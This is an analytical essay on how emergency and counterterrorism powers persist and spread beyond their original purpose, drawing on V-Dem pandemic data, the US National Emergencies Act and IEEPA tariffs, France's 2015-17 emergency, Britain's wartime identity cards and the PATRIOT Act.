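*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It measured erosion with data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that collects ratings from thousands of country experts.

The 75 percent figure is a relative increase, so it doesn't measure how often democracies decline during emergencies. If, hypothetically, 2 percent of democracies began to decline in a typical year without an emergency, the rate under one would be 3.5 percent, and the great majority of emergencies would pass without a decline. In the first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney put the increase at 59 percent. The size of the change suggests that the estimate depends a good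 deal on choices of data and method.

The two authors explained the earlier result for general readers in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The experts' ratings contained 54 episodes in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Controlling for economic development and inequality, among other things, the authors found that emergencies and declines tended to coincide. They added that 86 percent of the democracies that had both an emergency and a significant decline eventually collapsed. That figure excludes emergencies without a significant decline, so it is not the share of all emergencies that end in collapse.

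States of emergency could cause democratic decline or result from it. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan of Turkey used a state of emergency to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups. The emergency gave him legal tools he would otherwise have lacked, but a leader willing to do this might have found others. The 2019 paper described emergencies as both a symptom and an accelerator of decline, and its data cannot separate the two.

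Counting declarations also misses leaders who use similar powers without declaring an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government in India has issued so many presidential orders through quasi-emergency mechanisms that they amount to undeclared rule by decree. A count may also record a week of flood relief and a year of army rule as one declaration each. *Defining martial law* (2026) introduces EmPower, a dataset specifically on martial law.

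### Which pandemic powers lasted

Covid-19 gave researchers an unusual opportunity, because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few months. V-Dem researchers tracked 144 countries, and Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, explain how they measured abuse. They looked for seven kinds of violation:

- discriminatory measures
- breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend, such as freedom from torture
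- abusive enforcement
- emergency measures with no time limit
- excessive limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

Six of these score from 0 to 3 and the missing time limit scores from 0 to 2, so the maximum is 20 points. The index is a country's points divided by 20. A country with no time limit on its measures (2 points) and severe limits on its legislature (3) and its media (3) would score 0.40, which V-Dem classes as a major violation. A lockdown counts only if it is indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced, and postponing an election does not count in itself.

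In a follow-up, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) compared the first months of the pandemic with the same period a year later.

| Violations | Countries, second quarter of 2020 | Countries, second quarter of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18. This decline is inconsistent with a strict ratchet, in which powers never come back down, but fits partial persistence well. During 2020 alone, 55 countries' scores fell, 14 rose and 66 did not change. Only 14 countries had no violations that year, so roughly 50 of the unchanged countries had violations that stayed at the same level. Average scores stayed high throughout in the Middle East and North Africa, and in Asia and the Pacific.

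In 2020, 51 countries imposed emergency measures without a time limit, and 43 still had such measures in force in December. These countries included both democracies and autocracies. Kolvani and colleagues noted in July 2021 that many countries still had open-ended measures. The data end in June 2021, well before the pandemic was over, so they show how powers changed during the emergency but not what remained afterwards.

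Media restrictions were the most frequent violation, with 98 countries imposing major limits at some point in the fifteen months. They are also the weakest evidence of pandemic powers spreading. Because the coders could not separate new restrictions from old ones, they considered the general state of press freedom. A country that had censored its newspapers for decades could therefore be counted as a pandemic violator.

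V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2021* counted major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies and 32 democracies. Its results on democracies seem to conflict with Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2026 study of unlawful emergencies, but the two projects apply different standards. V-Dem's researchers compared governments with international norms, while Bjørnskov and Voigt compared them with their own constitutions, which may permit a great deal in an autocracy.

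Governments often defended harsh measures as necessary to save lives. Edgell and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's violations and its reported Covid-19 deaths. But their estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with a country at the threshold for major violations having anywhere from about 40 percent fewer deaths to 30 percent more than a country with none. Governments that censor the press can also hide deaths, which would make repression look more effective than it was. The result gives reason to doubt the governments' defense but doesn't refute it.

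Formal notice of an emergency measure was not a reliable sign of bad faith either. A government that derogates from a human rights treaty notifies others that it is temporarily suspending some of its obligations. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that states where democracy was already declining were more likely to derogate, but that derogations had mitigating effects once issued. The second step of the test for mission creep requires roughly this kind of open notice, which seems to have done some good even in countries with declining democracies.

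Researchers disagree about the pandemic's broader effect on democracy. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a literature review, cites work arguing that the pandemic hastened the growth of executive power in Hungary, India and El Salvador, among other countries, and work finding no further damage in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022, most of them early in that period, but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*.

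Courts seem to partly explain why emergency measures lasted in some countries and not in others. In Lesotho, the prime minister declared an emergency and shut down parliament in March 2020. The High Court ruled the shutdown illegal the next month, parliament resumed, and the country's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. In El Salvador, according to Kolvani and colleagues, courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary arrests and detentions. He defied the rulings, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges who had made them.

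## Emergency statutes traced from enactment to use

The histories of two American statutes, a French state of emergency and Britain's wartime identity cards can show who asked for an extension of an emergency power, who could have refused it, and what officials did with the power in the meantime. Indexes that compare countries cannot show these details. But these cases are well known partly because they caused trouble, so they can show how emergency powers come to be extended or put to new uses, but not how often this happens.

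### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a special committee of the US Senate found that four national emergencies were still legally in effect. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis of 1933, Harry Truman another during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon the other two. Becky Little writes for History.com that Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for declaring new ones. According to The New Republic's *Congress Needs to Rein in Presidential Emergency Powers Now*, Senator Frank Church compared such powers to a loaded gun that a reckless president could pick up and fire.

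A declaration under the National Emergencies Act unlocks powers granted by other laws, not by the Act itself. Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump's unprecedented use of emergency powers* counts 123 provisions granting such powers. One of them lets the president take over or shut down wire communications. The president must publish the declaration and name the provisions he intends to use, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The emergency lapses after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it.

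The main check was a "legislative veto", which let Congress end an emergency by majority vote in both houses without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case, INS v. Chadha, that such vetoes are unconstitutional. Two years later Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. With every member voting, ending an emergency against the president's wishes took 218 representatives and 51 senators before 1983. It now takes 290 and 67, so a president backed by 34 senators can keep an emergency going indefinitely.

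In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to divert billions of dollars of military construction money to a wall. Both houses voted to end it, but as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts, they could not overcome his veto. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed it. His administration had already planned to end that emergency a month later.

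The Act's other checks have been weak. It directs each house to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. Manne and Weinberger (2020), in *Trust the Process*, quote a finding by Congress's own researchers that, as of 2019, Congress had never done so. The yearly renewal deadline has become a formality. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* notes that an emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. The same list includes six emergencies, declared between 1983 and 2001, whose only purpose was to keep export controls running. The last was still in force in 2026.

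In 2020 Manne and Weinberger put the number of emergencies in force at 34. By 5 November 2026 the Brennan Center counted 51, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979. Presidents had declared 91 emergencies by June 2026, so at least 40 of those had ended, including ones over Nicaragua, Panama and apartheid South Africa. Some ended only because a successor replaced them.

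One of the 51 is the emergency that President George W. Bush declared three days after the September 11 attacks. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that Trump has extended it for a 25th year. A companion order lets the Treasury sanction people and groups it labels as terrorists. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, wrote that "no one decided the framework should be permanent" and that later presidents have used these powers against targets nobody had in mind when the powers were created, such as Venezuela and fentanyl traffickers.

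Her remark is close to the second step of the test for mission creep, which is whether the body that granted a power openly decided to change it. Congress passed the Act to restrain emergency government, and presidents have used it to run export controls and sanctions for decades without a vote to continue them. That counts as creep, though not all of it is alarming. According to the Cato Institute's *Emergency Exit Strategy*, 30 of the 33 emergencies in force in 2019 were sanctions programs, most of them fairly uncontroversial. The border wall is a worse case because Congress openly decided to refuse, and the president's veto defeated that decision.

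### From sanctions to worldwide tariffs

Most of those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. When the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, IEEPA lets him regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals. For four decades presidents used it mainly to freeze assets and restrict trade with adversaries.

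In August 2019 Trump tweeted that American companies were "hereby ordered" to look for alternatives to China, and cited the statute as his authority. Nothing came of it then. Reason's *Trump Realized He Can Just Do Things. Who Can Stop Him?* (2026) traces how he returned to the statute in 2025. In February he ordered tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing the flow of fentanyl. In April he declared the trade deficit an emergency and imposed tariffs on most of the world. The average US tariff rate rose from 2.6 to 13 percent over the year, partly because of these orders.

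On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3, in Learning Resources v. Trump, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it never mentions tariffs or duties, and that the government could not cite a law in which Congress had used "regulate" to authorize a tax. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs. Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs congressional power in tariff ruling* explains that the majority disagreed about method. Roberts and two other conservatives relied partly on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires Congress to be explicit when it delegates a major power. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

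The government had a serious historical argument for the 2025 tariffs. In 1971 Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on imports, and an appeals court later upheld it under an older wartime statute that let the president "regulate" imports. Congress used the same word in IEEPA two years after that decision, and the administration argued that Congress had thereby granted the power to impose tariffs. But Congress had also responded to Nixon's surcharge directly, in Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. Congress seems unlikely to have meant to remove those limits three years later with one word.

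The tariffs seem to have widened the use of the emergency statute without an open decision by Congress. But the change took weeks and everyone could see it, so it was hardly creep in the ordinary sense. It resembled the sudden "authority leaps" that Kreuder-Sonnen found in international organizations, except that a court reversed it within about a year.

Within hours of the ruling, Trump used Section 122 to announce a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world. He raised it to 15 percent the next day. Section 122 caps the tariff rate and limits tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. It also has a narrower purpose, addressing balance-of-payments deficits. *The Supreme Court Didn't Fully End the Trade War* (Tuccille, 2026) cites economists who doubt that a country with a floating exchange rate can have a deficit of the kind the law describes. The ruling therefore moved the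 president from an unlimited power to a limited one whose use was also open to challenge.

The Court's tariff ruling did not end the emergency. On 24 March, a month after the ruling, Trump continued the national emergency over the trade deficit for another year. The justices also did not decide how far courts should defer to a president's claim that an emergency exists, as Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring one of the tariff cases, points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications* (2026). That question matters more for other emergency powers, because a president who declares a doubtful emergency and then uses a power that the statute clearly grants might still win in court.

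### France's state of emergency, 2015 to 2017

French law gives courts and parliament a larger role during an emergency, but this did not prevent the powers from spreading. On the night of 13 November 2015, after attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. The declaration let officials ban gatherings, search homes without a judge's warrant and confine people to their home towns. Within a week parliament extended it for three months, with six votes against in the National Assembly and none in the Senate. Parliament also amended the 1955 law. The new wording, which did not mention terrorism, let officials put someone under house arrest if there were "serious reasons" to think that his behavior threatened security and public order.

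Two weeks after the attacks, a UN climate conference opened near Paris. The government banned the planned marches, and the interior minister put 24 climate activists under house arrest, though nobody suspected them of terrorism. Some of them challenged this in court, and in December the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the minister could confine people over dangers other than the one that had led to the emergency. It accepted his argument that violent protests would distract police from the terrorist threat. Under that reasoning, almost anything that occupies the police could justify an emergency measure.

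Police also used the emergency powers against ordinary crime. They carried out more than 3,000 searches in the first few months, of which only a handful led to terrorism investigations and hundreds led to proceedings over illegal weapons or drugs. Authorities then used the powers to restrict labor protests. In a 2017 report, *A right not a threat*, Amnesty International counted 639 orders that kept particular people away from demonstrations, 574 of which concerned protests against a labor reform.

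Parliament extended the emergency six times, always by large majorities, and it ended on 1 November 2017. The expiry date forced a public vote each time, but only on whether to continue the state of emergency, never on whether to use it against protesters. Legislators who feared another attack could not easily object to one use of the power while keeping the rest. By the second renewal they knew it had been used against climate activists, so a defender of the government could say they had accepted the wider use. They seem only to have tolerated it, however, and the test requires an open decision.

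The law that replaced the state of emergency, passed in October 2017, put modified versions of four emergency measures into ordinary law: security zones around events, the closure of places of worship, limits on a person's movements, and home searches. Parliament debated them openly, confined them to preventing terrorism and required a judge to approve the searches. It also set them to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and in July 2021 made them permanent. By the test, this was a new mandate. Counting how many emergency powers survived would miss much of what changed, because the new mandate narrowed the targets, tightened one of the methods and removed the time limit.

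In June 2017 the Constitutional Council ruled that the provision officials had used to keep many protesters away from demonstrations had too few safeguards, and struck it down. By then the emergency had less than five months left.

### Britain's wartime identity cards

Britain's wartime national registration scheme spread to new uses for years before the government abolished most of it. Parliament passed the National Registration Act in September 1939, within days of declaring war, and every civilian received a number and an identity card. The government wanted the register for conscription, for rationing and to update its population figures. A uniformed police officer could demand to see the card, and anyone not carrying it had to produce it at a police station within two days.

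More and more offices used the register. The Post Office asked for identity cards before handing over parcels or savings, and after 1948 the new National Health Service used registration numbers for its patients. By 1950, according to a widely cited count, 39 government agencies were using the records. The theory of one more use predicts this spread, since the government had already paid for a complete list of the population.

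The police also used the identity cards. In December 1950 a constable, Harold Muckle, stopped Clarence Willcock driving in north London and demanded his card. Willcock refused on principle, and the magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment. He appealed on the ground that the emergency behind the National Registration Act was over. The Act was to remain in force until the government formally declared that emergency at an end. Ministers had ended other wartime measures but had never made that declaration for this Act.

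In June 1951 seven judges heard Willcock v Muckle and upheld the conviction. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, nevertheless criticized the police for routinely demanding identity cards from motorists they stopped for any reason. Parliament had passed the Act for security purposes, he said, and using wartime laws in this way after the war tended to turn law-abiding people into lawbreakers. His reasoning was close to the first step of the test, though he had no power to act on the result.

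Goddard's remarks embarrassed the government and encouraged opponents of the cards, but the cards stayed in use. The Conservatives won the general election that October after campaigning against wartime controls, and in February 1952 the new health minister announced that people no longer needed to carry a card. The health service kept the register and its numbers. How much the case contributed is hard to say, because the new government wanted to cut controls and staff and might have scrapped the cards anyway, and they had few defenders by then. Still, the cards had lasted almost seven years after the war, mainly because the Act let ministers decide when the emergency was over, a weakness the US National Emergencies Act shares.

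### Proposals to reform US emergency law

In November 2026 Somin and Joshua Braver, another law professor, proposed taking that decision away from the president. Somin set out the plan in a Just Security article, and a chapter by both is to appear in a Cato Institute handbook. Declarations under the National Emergencies Act would lapse after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, unless Congress passed a law to continue them. Actions under IEEPA would lapse after 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them, and courts could examine whether an "unusual and extraordinary threat" existed. Somin would also bar the use of IEEPA sanctions against democratic allies and tighten the rules on deploying troops at home.

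The short deadlines would end an emergency unless Congress acted to continue it, whereas emergencies now continue if Congress does nothing. Other reformers agree on this principle but propose different periods. The Brennan Center has proposed 30 days for declarations, with separate rules for IEEPA, and the Cato Institute earlier suggested 20 days for declarations and 90 for IEEPA. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* describes a looser version, in which a declaration would last until 60 days into the next session of Congress.

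The chief practical objection concerns sanctions. Lawfare's *Emergency Powers Reform Advances* warns that requiring Congress to approve dozens of sanctions programs every year would be "a very heavy lift". With 51 emergencies in force, yearly approval would mean about one vote a week. Congress might let useful sanctions lapse by accident, or approve them all in a single bill without reviewing them. Exempting IEEPA would avoid the problem, but it is the statute presidents use most, and Trump used it for his tariffs. Moving long-running sanctions into ordinary legislation would be better, because a program in place since 1979 is an ongoing policy that Congress has had plenty of time to vote on.

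France's six renewals suggest that deadlines alone would probably not be enough. Somin and Braver therefore pair them with "strong, nondeferential judicial review", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Rethinking Conservative Approaches to Executive Power* (2026), Somin argues that courts should demand proof that an emergency exists. This would have made it harder to declare an emergency over a trade deficit that had lasted for decades. It would have done less to protect the climate activists, because the Paris attacks were a real emergency and the problem was how officials used their powers. Courts can police how officials use emergency powers only if the statute ties each power to the threat that justified it, as the French law of 2017 did.

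Congress has considered milder reforms without enacting them. In 2022, senators as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Mike Lee supported bills with a 30-day limit, and Lee introduced another in 2023 that went to committee. Any such bill needs either the signature of the president whose powers it would cut or a two-thirds majority in both houses, which Congress failed to reach over the border wall.

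## How counterterrorism powers were used after 2001

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Critics often cite Section 213, on secret searches, and Section 215, on business records, as examples of mission creep. Official records support this charge much better for Section 215 than for Section 213.

### Section 213 and the drug cases

Section 213 lets police search a home or office and tell the occupant later, normally within 30 days. Critics call this a "sneak and peek" search. A judge can allow the delay on reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice may lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, among other listed harms. In some cases officers may also seize items. According to *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014), police often stage these seizures to look like burglaries.

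Federal agents made 47 delayed-notice searches between September 2001 and April 2003, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Judges issued 5,601 delayed-notice warrants in 2012 and close to 20,000 in fiscal year 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) reports that fewer than 250 terrorism investigations used them in 2020. The U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* records 16,987 requests in the year to September 2023, of which judges denied 73. Drug offenses accounted for 72 percent of the warrants, the same share as in fiscal 2018, while fraud accounted for 6 percent and weapons for 5 percent.

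Congress never confined Section 213 to terrorism, though EFF treats such figures as proof that a terrorism power became an everyday tool. The section covers evidence of any federal crime, and the Act's full title lists enhancing law enforcement's investigative tools among its aims. Opponents pointed this out before the vote. Jerrold Nadler, whose New York district included the World Trade Center site, asked of its use in all criminal investigations, "What does that have to do with terrorism?" Bobby Scott of Virginia said the whole bill could have passed weeks earlier if it had been limited to terrorism. Congress passed the bill anyway, so under the two-step test the use of Section 213 in drug cases reflects how broadly it was drafted rather than later drift.

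Police had also made secret searches in drug cases long before 2001. Federal appeals courts ruled on them in methamphetamine cases in the 1980s and 1990s, and disagreed about whether the Constitution requires notice. In 2000 Congress dropped a delayed-notice provision from a methamphetamine bill. Congress gave the Justice Department this power a year later, much as Higgs's account of shelved plans would predict. The department told Congress that the provision was critical for fighting terrorism and that it merely codified existing practice. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that objected to the searches, acknowledged that they predated the Act.

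Defenders can fairly say that a delayed-notice warrant still requires a judge's approval and probable cause, and that the occupant eventually learns of the search. The remaining complaint is that officials emphasized terrorists in public when the provision also applied to drug dealers.

The rise in the numbers is also hard to interpret. Witmer-Rich found that the counts probably mix house searches with covert GPS tracking, phone location tracking and e-mail collection. Police had done some of this tracking without a warrant, so part of the increase may come from new warrants for old practices, which would mean more judicial control. Congress ordered the counts in 2005, at Senator Russell Feingold's urging, to monitor secret entries into homes, but the number of those entries can't be determined from them.

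Terrorism investigations are rare, so a power available for all crimes would be used mostly for other crimes even if agents used it in every terrorism case. The low share of terrorism cases is therefore also weaker evidence than it seems.

### Section 215 and everyone's phone records

Before 2001 the FBI could ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, for records from four kinds of business: carriers, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental companies. Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended this power to "any tangible things" held by anyone, for investigations into international terrorism or foreign spying. In 2006 Congress required that the records be relevant to an authorized investigation.

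According to the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, 2014), the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in late 2001, under presidential orders renewed every 30 to 45 days. The surveillance court approved the program under Section 215 in May 2006, more than four years later. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call but not its content, and the court's order covered nearly all calls that certain companies handled.

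The government's argument depended on the word "relevant". It claimed that the whole collection of call records was relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere in it and analysts could trace unknown contacts only by searching all of it. That reasoning has no obvious limit, since any database with one useful entry would qualify.

The rules for searching the database were stricter than the rules for adding records to it. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a phone number was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then retrieve records in three steps, covering the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every phone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach 127,550 numbers (50 + 2,500 + 125,000). In January 2014 President Obama ordered analysts to stop after two steps, which would cut the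 total in this example to 2,550.

PCLOB concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Calling all of them relevant made the word circular and limitless.
- Phone companies had to supply new records every day, although the statute concerned records they already had.
- The statute let the FBI obtain records but gave the NSA no power to collect anything.

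The program's targets widened from suspects to almost every phone user, and its methods widened too, but its purpose stayed the same. The board found no evidence of bad faith and no significant intentional misuse, and it attributed the program's repeated rule violations to its size and technical complexity. Congress had extended Section 215 twice while the program ran, and the government, which had offered members a classified paper describing the program before those votes, argued that Congress had approved it. The board rejected the argument because treating a vote on a public text as approval of a secret interpretation would leave voters unable to hold anyone responsible. By the two-step test, the program is one of the clearest cases of mission creep in the American record. The surveillance court published no explanation of its reasoning until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's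 leaks had made the program public.

The board also found that the program had shown "minimal value" against terrorism. It could identify no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They thought the majority had focused too narrowly on past plots, because the program could also help officials quickly rule out links to the United States after an attack abroad. The majority accepted that this had some value but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records.

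In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorize bulk collection. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request only those within two steps of an approved number. Even with these limits, the NSA received 534 million call records, including duplicates, on 40 targets in 2017. In 2018 it deleted all the call records it had gathered under the new law because companies had sent some it had no right to receive. It stopped using the program early in 2019. The oversight board later reported that the reformed program had cost about $100 million and had led to one significant investigation.

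Section 215 itself expired on 15 March 2020. The two houses passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House never held a final vote. For new investigations, the FBI went back to the narrower pre-2001 list of businesses whose records it could seek, though it could keep using the expired power in existing investigations. The expiry counts against a strict ratchet theory, but the sunset clause was not enough by itself. Congress had renewed the power several times while the bulk program was secret, and let it lapse only after a leak, a court ruling and two critical assessments of the program's value.

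### The 2001 authorization of force

A week after the attacks, President Bush signed a resolution allowing him to use force against those he determined had planned, authorized, committed or aided them, or had harbored those who did. Vrablic recounts in *On Target* that the White House's draft would also have allowed force to "deter and preempt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", but Congress rejected this as too broad. Unlike Section 213, the resolution therefore had a fairly narrow purpose that legislators had chosen deliberately. But it had no end date and named no enemy or country.

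Presidents used the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force against groups that had played no part in the September 11 attacks. By the end of 2016, the Obama administration's list of groups covered by the resolution included al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, al-Shabaab in Somalia and Islamic State, and American forces were fighting in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. President Biden's administration cited the resolution for the 2022 raid in Syria that killed Islamic State's leader.

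Government lawyers relied on the idea of "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the resolution. In 2012 the Defense Department's general counsel defined one as an organized armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was fighting the United States or its coalition partners. Courts accepted a version of the idea in detainee cases, and in December 2011 Congress wrote it into a law on military detention. Congress thus openly endorsed part of the wider reading, but for holding prisoners rather than starting new campaigns.

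Islamic State is a harder case, because al-Qaeda disowned it in early 2014 and the two were fighting each other when the American strikes began that summer. Vrablic treats it as a group founded long after the attacks. The government replied that it was al-Qaeda in Iraq under a new name, which had pledged loyalty to Osama bin Laden in 2004 and had fought American troops for years. On this view, an enemy should not escape a war by quarreling with its allies. This is a serious argument, but it means that a mandate can follow an organization through every split and change of name, and under the government's account nobody is responsible for deciding when the connection has become too thin.

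In February 2015 Obama sent Congress a draft authorization for the use of force against Islamic State that would have expired after three years, but neither house voted on it. Congress still funded the campaign every year. Unlike the votes on Section 215, the funding votes took place in full public view, but legislators who doubted the campaign's legal basis would have found it hard to vote against paying for troops already in combat. This widening looks like mission creep for which Congress shares the blame.

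The courts and the executive ended some uses of the 2001 resolution. The Justice Department had claimed that it allowed the NSA to intercept Americans' international calls without a warrant. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim about military commissions in 2006, and in January 2007 the administration put the wiretapping under the surveillance court. Congress later authorized a revised program in a separate statute, Section 702. Vrablic counts the 2017 strikes on the Syrian government as a use of the resolution, but the Trump administration justified them mainly by the president's constitutional powers. In December 2025 Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq but left the 2001 resolution in force.

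### Terrorist finance and ordinary money laundering

Title III of the PATRIOT Act made banks check their customers more closely and share more information with the government. Under Section 314, investigators can ask banks across the country whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In 2003 it emerged that the FBI had used this power to investigate a Las Vegas strip-club owner suspected of bribing local politicians. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had voted for the Act, objected that Congress had meant it for terrorists.

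The text of Section 314 supports the FBI, because it covers people suspected of "terrorist acts or money laundering activities", and laundering the proceeds of bribery is money laundering. The outcome of the test depends on whether it uses the purpose legislators had in mind or the one they enacted. The enacted text is the better baseline because everyone could read it before the vote. However, few members had much time to do so, which is a good argument against passing a long bill in six weeks.

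*Mission Creep in National Security Law* (Baldwin and Koslosky, 2012) defines mission creep more widely, as the use of anti-terrorism legislation for other offenses and for activities that its drafters did not contemplate. Baldwin and Koslosky also analyze the Act's financial provisions and argue for more judicial oversight of how investigators use the information. Their definition covers cases that the two-step test can miss, since a legislature may approve a power without grasping its reach. Its weakness is that it requires a judgment about what drafters contemplated, and drafters at the Justice Department had surely contemplated money laundering.

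Some powers listed as post-2001 are much older. Coyne and Yatsyshina include civil asset forfeiture, which lets the government seize property it links to crime without convicting the owner. Federal agents were using it heavily in drug cases by the 1980s, so its survival after 2001 is weak evidence of what happens to counterterrorism powers.

### British councils and an Icelandic bank

British newspapers accused local councils of using "anti-terror laws" against people who let their dogs foul the pavement. The councils were using the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, which dates from 2000, before the attacks. Its purposes included preventing or detecting crime and preventing disorder, and ministers gave councils access to its powers by order. The government had introduced it partly to put existing surveillance on a legal footing, as the new Human Rights Act required. Councils said covert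 observation helped them catch rogue traders, benefit cheats and people who dumped waste.

In the best-known case, council officials in Poole, on the south coast of England, watched Jenny Paton, her partner and their children for about three weeks in early 2008, following them on journeys to school. The officials wrongly suspected the family of lying about living in a school's catchment area. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the operation had been unlawful because it had not served a proper purpose under the Act and was neither necessary nor proportionate.

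Watching people for dog fouling or littering was petty but within the mandate, because Parliament had allowed surveillance for crime in general, however minor. Watching a family to check its address went beyond that mandate. Parliament then narrowed it. Since November 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance, and they can use it only for offenses that carry at least six months in prison or that involve selling alcohol or tobacco to children. Councils' use of the power was already declining before the reform and fell further in the following years, so the reform doesn't explain the whole decline.

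On 8 October 2008, the Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank that had just collapsed. Some 300,000 British savers had money in its online accounts, and Iceland seemed likely to protect only domestic depositors. Icelanders were furious that an ally had treated their bank like al-Qaeda, and tens of thousands signed a petition declaring that they were not terrorists.

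Under the relevant part of the 2001 Act, the Treasury may freeze assets without any link to terrorism if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or a person living abroad has taken, or is likely to take, action harmful to the British economy. The provision replaced a peacetime power from 1964. Both houses of Parliament had to approve the Landsbanki order within 28 days, and it could last no more than two years. The Treasury lifted it in June 2009.

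Under the test, the freeze was not mission creep. Parliament had put an economic power into a statute with "anti-terrorism" in its title, where few members of the public would look for it, and the power was first used against a bank. Iceland still had a reasonable grievance about the label, which did separate damage by suggesting that the whole country's finances were suspect.

### Drug cartels as terrorists

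The United States has recently extended the terrorist label further, to drug cartels and gangs. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to begin designating cartels as terrorist organizations. A month later the State Department listed eight groups, including Mexico's Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels, the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and MS-13. It added gangs from Haiti and Ecuador later that year. Officials used a 1996 statute on foreign terrorist organizations and the sanctions order that Bush issued after September 11.

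Once a group is designated under the 1996 law, knowingly giving it "material support" is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. An avocado grower who pays a cartel for protection could in principle be guilty. In May 2025 prosecutors in San Diego brought the first such charges against alleged leaders of a Sinaloa faction. They also charged them with narco-terrorism, an offense Congress created when it renewed the PATRIOT Act in 2006.

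Whether the cartel designations fit the 1996 law depends largely on its definition of terrorist activity, which covers attacks with guns and explosives but not those committed "for mere personal monetary gain". Critics say the law excludes cartels because they kill to make money. Supporters answer that the cartels also murder candidates and police chiefs, fight armies and control territory, so their violence is no longer merely for profit. They add that Colombia's FARC, which financed itself through cocaine, was on the original list in 1997. But FARC wanted to overthrow a government, while the Sinaloa cartel mostly wants the Mexican government to leave it alone. The supporters' reading is plausible for some groups and weaker for others.

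Congress granted this power but did not vote on the change in its use. The statute only requires the State Department to notify congressional leaders seven days before a designation, and Congress can block or revoke one by passing a law. Because the change was public but made without a decision by Congress, it is another case of abrupt widening, like the tariffs.

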